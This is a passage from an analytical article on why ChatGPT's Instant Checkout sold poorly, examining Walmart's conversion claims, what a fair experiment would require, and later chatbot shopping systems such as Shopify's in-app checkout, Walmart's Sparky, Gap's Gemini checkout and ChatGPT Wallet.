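Walmart has not published the two conversion rates either. A drop from 3% to 1% and a drop from 0.3% to 0.1% are both threefold, but the second would mean hardly any ChatGPT shoppers bought anything from Walmart by either route. That would suggest that low sales had more to do with people only browsing than with where they paid.

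Walmart also had an interest in the result. When Danker gave the figure, he was promoting Sparky as the better way to shop in ChatGPT, and he told Axios that it would bring Walmart's "trusted experience into more places". Sparky was also good for Walmart's advertising business. On March 4, he told investors that advertisers pay Walmart to help sell their products, and that Sparky would let Walmart keep choosing which products ChatGPT users saw and in what order. Instant Checkout left those choices to OpenAI.

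This is a reason to want more detail, but not to think that Danker made the figure up. Walmart had announced the partnership with some fanfare and was still working with OpenAI, so admitting to poor results was a little embarrassing for both companies. A retailer that was selling a lot through Instant Checkout would also have had good reason to keep it until Sparky had proved itself. Products probably sold less well through the checkout than on Walmart's website, but "three times" is not a reliable measure of how much of the difference the checkout caused.

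### What a fair test would need

A fair test would show the same products to similar people and change only how they pay. OpenAI could have randomly assigned ChatGPT users to see either a "Buy" button or a link for the same Walmart product. It could then have measured purchases as a share of everyone who saw the product, not just those who clicked.

Comparing shoppers who got Instant Checkout with shoppers who got a link would show whether Instant Checkout sold less, but not why. A third group could use a checkout inside ChatGPT that is connected to their Walmart account, including their existing cart and member benefits. If this group bought as much as the link group, the one-item design was at fault. If it bought much less, shoppers probably didn't want to pay in a chat.

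The test would also have to follow people for several days and count what they bought from Walmart by any route. Danker told investors that a customer might start in ChatGPT and finish in Walmart's app a day later, and a count that stopped when the chat ended would miss that sale. Total spending matters too, because a shopper who follows a link for vitamins may also buy $80 of groceries.

Such a test would not have needed many people. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, roughly 800 shoppers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard calculation. If they were 0.3% and 0.1%, it would take about 8,000 in each group. Walmart and OpenAI could surely have found that many in five months. They may have run such a test privately, but neither has published one.

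To test whether the shortage of merchants held back adoption, OpenAI would have to compare users who saw a "Buy" button on a few of their search results with users who saw one on nearly all of them. Sales at one retailer aren't enough, because they don't show what happens when shoppers can buy almost anything. OpenAI could not have run this experiment across most kinds of shopping, because it had connected at most a few dozen Shopify merchants.

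## What later ways of buying through chatbots say about the cause

The ways of buying through chatbots that followed Instant Checkout can roughly substitute for the test that Walmart and OpenAI never published. Each removed some of the suspected defects and kept others, so its results could support or weaken particular explanations. But few results are public, and most of the successors changed several things at once.

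### Shopify stores inside ChatGPT

Since March 24, 2026, shoppers who find a Shopify merchant's product in ChatGPT have paid in the merchant's own store, through an in-app browser. The merchant runs the checkout, charges the card, and collects the same sales tax as on any other online order. The shopper can enter a discount code or put three $20 items in one cart to get free shipping.

ChatGPT already received merchants' product information through Shopify Catalog, and OpenAI told them that "no additional work" was necessary. That information can still be out of date when ChatGPT recommends a product, but shoppers see the current price and stock when they reach the merchant's store.

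The change addressed the shortage of Shopify merchants, the tax question and the inflexible checkout on the same day, and it also meant that OpenAI no longer handled the payment. Strong sales would therefore fit all four explanations. Weak sales would be more informative, because if people still bought little from millions of shops with full checkouts, the most likely reason would be that most ChatGPT users were only browsing.

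The best available figure comes from Shopify's results for the third quarter of 2026. In *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*, Rijo (2026) reports that shoppers referred by AI tools placed 3.3 times as many orders as a year earlier, while merchants' total sales rose 29% to $119.1 billion. Rijo calls the AI orders "still a trickle beside the pile". For example, if AI tools had referred three of every 1,000 orders a year earlier, and total orders grew as fast as sales, the share would now be about eight in 1,000.

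This growth shows that more people are buying from shops they reach through AI, but not that the in-app browser sells more than the "Buy" button did. The figure combines ChatGPT with other AI tools. If Shopify compared the quarter with the same one in 2025, as companies usually do, the earlier period ended one day after Instant Checkout launched, so the figure would compare links before Instant Checkout with links after it.

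### Walmart's Sparky

Walmart's app is the closest to a test of the checkout's design, because the retailer and the chatbot stayed the same. A shopper who finds a product in ChatGPT can move into what OpenAI calls "a tailored Walmart environment", link a Walmart account, use its loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Walmart runs the checkout and collects the tax, as it already did.

Danker had promised investors that Sparky would combine everything into one order. If separate boxes were the reason people didn't buy, Sparky should convert nearly as well as links to Walmart's website. If it does much worse, it becomes more likely that shoppers don't want to pay in a chat.

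Sparky also changed who takes the payment. Someone who wouldn't give OpenAI a card number might willingly use the card already saved with Walmart, even in the same chat window. Good results could therefore mean either that shoppers had disliked the one-item checkout or that they hadn't trusted OpenAI with their cards. Customers who link an account are also likely to be regular Walmart shoppers, so a conversion rate that counted only them would make the app look more effective than it is.

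Walmart does not appear to have published order numbers or a conversion rate for Sparky in ChatGPT. Early figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because at launch the app worked only in web browsers, with iPhone and Android versions due "shortly".

Apps do little to solve the shortage of merchants. Walmart can afford to build and maintain one, but a candle shop with a few hundred orders a year probably can't, and its customers might not bother to connect it. Even if Sparky did very well, that would be little evidence of whether Instant Checkout could have worked for a million small shops.

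### Gap's checkout in Gemini

On the day OpenAI explained why it was leaving checkout to merchants, the clothing company Gap announced that it would let people buy its products inside Google's chatbot, Gemini. Retail TouchPoints' *Gap Dives into AI Commerce with Checkout on Google Gemini* (2026) reported that shoppers would "soon" be able to buy products from Old Navy, Gap, Banana Republic and Athleta there.

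The orders use the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's open standard for connecting AI systems to retailers. Google built it for "direct, instant purchases" in Gemini and in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. By default, the retailer connects its checkout system to Google's, and the shopper pays without leaving the chat. Google calls this native checkout. Retailers with unusual branding or a complicated checkout can ask for approval to show their own checkout inside a frame in Google's product.

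Google's design keeps payment in the chat, which OpenAI abandoned, but gives some retailers more control over it. It also supports linking a shopper's identity to a retailer account, which could let a shop recognize its members before they pay. That would fix one of the complaints about Instant Checkout.

Sales tax should be a minor issue for Gap, which already has to collect it widely because it has shops across the country. If Google opened its checkout to small sellers, states could ask whether Google was a marketplace facilitator, as they could have asked about OpenAI.

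If Gap sold a lot through Gemini, that would strongly suggest that people are willing to pay in a chat. It wouldn't show that they would have paid in ChatGPT, because many people already have a card saved with Google and are used to paying with it. Gap was also adopting a tool that helps shoppers choose a size, so better sales might come partly from shoppers being more confident that the clothes would fit.

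Google also still selects which merchants can use its checkout. Its help page limits the checkout to products eligible in the United States and to "select merchants". Google asks other merchants to fill in a form to express interest. A slow rollout at Google would support the view that connecting merchants is difficult even for a company that has collected shops' product data for years.

Etsy may eventually offer a better comparison than Gap. The Keyword named Etsy and the furniture retailer Wayfair as the first live retailers in Google's checkout. Etsy had also sold through Instant Checkout, so its conversion rates in the two chatbots would show how the same marketplace fared under two designs, though with different users. Google's decision to continue is weaker evidence, because Google has a search business to protect and may accept poor sales for a while. It does show that Google did not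 regard OpenAI's experience as proof that shoppers would refuse to buy through a chatbot.

### The Visa agreement

OpenAI returned to payments less than three months after its March post. On June 10, 2026, Visa said it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT so that AI agents could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's product and strategy chief, in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finds and buys a pair. OpenAI would provide the agent, while Visa would authorize the payment and watch for fraud. Visa promised spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants.

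The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* called OpenAI's agreement with Visa "more promise than product" because the companies gave no launch date, price or design. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), they did not yet know what users would see. The announcement therefore produced no sales that could help explain Instant Checkout's failure.

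The Associated Press reported, without citing a source, that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because they found the 4% fee too expensive. Some merchants surely objected to the fee, but according to Finkelstein, others were still waiting to be let in, so the fee can't have stopped those merchants.

Visa also had to consider who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Forestell told Fortune (2026) that the difficult case is when the customer's intention and the merchant's processing were both correct but "something happened in the middle". For example, an agent might misread a size. Visa was changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems.

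### How an order works in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It first worked through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, for adults in the United States who had a ChatGPT Pro subscription and a US-issued card from one of the three networks (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

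Suppose a user with a saved card asks a dot for size 10 running shoes under $120. The dot finds a pair for $90 and takes it to the shop's checkout, where the shop adds $5 for shipping and $5.40 in tax. If the last pair sold five minutes ago, the dot can find that out on the shop's website before asking the user to pay. With Instant Checkout, the user might have found out only after tapping "Buy".

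The user then reviews the shoes, the total of $100.40 and the card to be charged. Approving the purchase requires Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check and creates a record of what the user authorized, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). If the shop received an order for size 11, the record could help show that the agent made the mistake.

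After the approval, the card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiration date. The agent presumably enters these in the shop's ordinary payment form. The shop charges the token, and the network passes the charge to the real card. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number, so a malicious website could not trick the agent into revealing it.

The shop ships the shoes and handles any return. The customer keeps the card's usual rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. The shop calculates the tax with its own system and collects it.

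Because the sale takes place on the shop's website, OpenAI looks less like a marketplace than it did with Instant Checkout. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC, that OpenAI is also taking no cut of purchases for now. But OpenAI still helps arrange the payment, and a state could conceivably object to that.

### Why most merchants don't have to sign up

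Instant Checkout needed a special connection to each merchant's systems. A Wallet token takes the form of an ordinary card, so a shop that accepts cards online already has most of what it needs. The agent can read the shop's pages and use its cart much as a person would.

American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments* had reported that payment analysts expected agents to be able to use websites designed for people soon, so AI companies would not need to build special connections. In principle, Wallet could work from its first day at any online shop that accepted the right cards and allowed the agent to use its site.

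Website owners may have to do some work to let the agent in. Many sites use firewalls to block automated visitors, and a firewall may not distinguish a shopping agent from a program that copies prices. OpenAI's agents therefore add a digital signature that the firewall can check to each request. According to OpenAI's guide for website owners, sites hosted by Vercel need no changes because Vercel verifies these signatures automatically. Owners whose firewall doesn't recognize the traffic have to set up the check themselves.

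A shop's fraud checks may also flag an agent as suspicious, because it is an automated program paying with a card number the shop has never seen. The shop might decline the payment, or accept it and cancel the order later. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies such as Riskified and Signifyd, and with payment companies including Stripe and Adyen, to reduce such mistakes. Constantin writes that OpenAI has also published a playbook on how businesses can let its agents in, upload product feeds and set up profiles in ChatGPT.

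Some companies are blocking agents on purpose. Two days before Wallet's release, United Airlines said it would stop agents from booking tickets. Amazon doesn't let them buy on its platform, and its refusal matters most for shopping because so many Americans look for products there.

Across the web, blocking is still uncommon but may be increasing. *What is ChatGPT Agent?*, a page by Known Agents, a company that tracks AI visitors to websites, shows that 7% of the top 1,000 sites were blocking OpenAI's browsing agent on November 8, 2026. An earlier, undated copy of the page gives 1%. These figures come from robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. They miss sites that block only with a firewall, and they cover many sites that sell nothing.

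Wallet could eventually provide better evidence than Instant Checkout did of which merchants refuse to take part. When OpenAI admitted shops individually, outsiders couldn't tell whether an absent shop had refused or just hadn't been admitted yet. With Wallet, the agent can use any shop unless something blocks it. OpenAI warns that some sites block its agents unintentionally, but a company that knows about the block and keeps it has clearly refused.

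### What Wallet says about the original failure

By early December, OpenAI had apparently published no figures for Wallet's orders, completed payments or declined payments. Even heavy use by Pro subscribers over three weeks would have been weak evidence of how other people would use it. According to Inquisitr, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones. Pro subscribers are only some of the paying users, and they are probably keener on AI than most shoppers.

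OpenAI's choices are currently more informative. The company still has shoppers save a card with it and approve payments through it, although this was supposed to have driven them away. It dropped the separate connection to each merchant, its own checkout display and, at least for now, the fee. This suggests that by November OpenAI considered the merchants' side of Instant Checkout a bigger problem than shoppers' unwillingness to pay.

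OpenAI could also accept that shoppers were reluctant in 2025 and still expect Wallet to succeed. In Instant Checkout the user did most of the work of buying, while a dot can do the whole errand and ask only for approval. OpenAI may believe that people who had no reason to pay for a mug in a chat will pay there if doing so saves them half an hour of comparing products and filling in forms.

OpenAI eventually wants users to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time, though the first version of Wallet still asks the user to approve every purchase. Shoppers' reluctance may matter more for delegated purchases. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) cites Riskified research in which only 16% of consumers were comfortable with an agent spending their money on its own. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for Spreedly,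 a payments company, 52% said fear of fraud was the main reason they wouldn't let AI shop for them. Both companies sell protection against this kind of fraud.

Most of the successors changed several of the suspected defects together:

| Way of buying | Paying in the chat | Few merchants | Platform's tax duty | Inflexible checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify's in-app browser | Removed: shopper pays in the merchant's store | Removed for Shopify merchants | Almost certainly removed | Removed |
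| Walmart's Sparky | Kept, but Walmart takes the payment | Kept: each retailer needs its own app | No issue: Walmart already collects | Mostly removed |
| Gap in Gemini | Kept | Kept: Google selects merchants | Minor for Gap, open for small sellers | Partly removed |
| Visa agreement and ChatGPT Wallet | Partly kept: user approves, agent pays on the shop's site | Mostly removed, except where sites block agents | Probably removed | Mostly removed |
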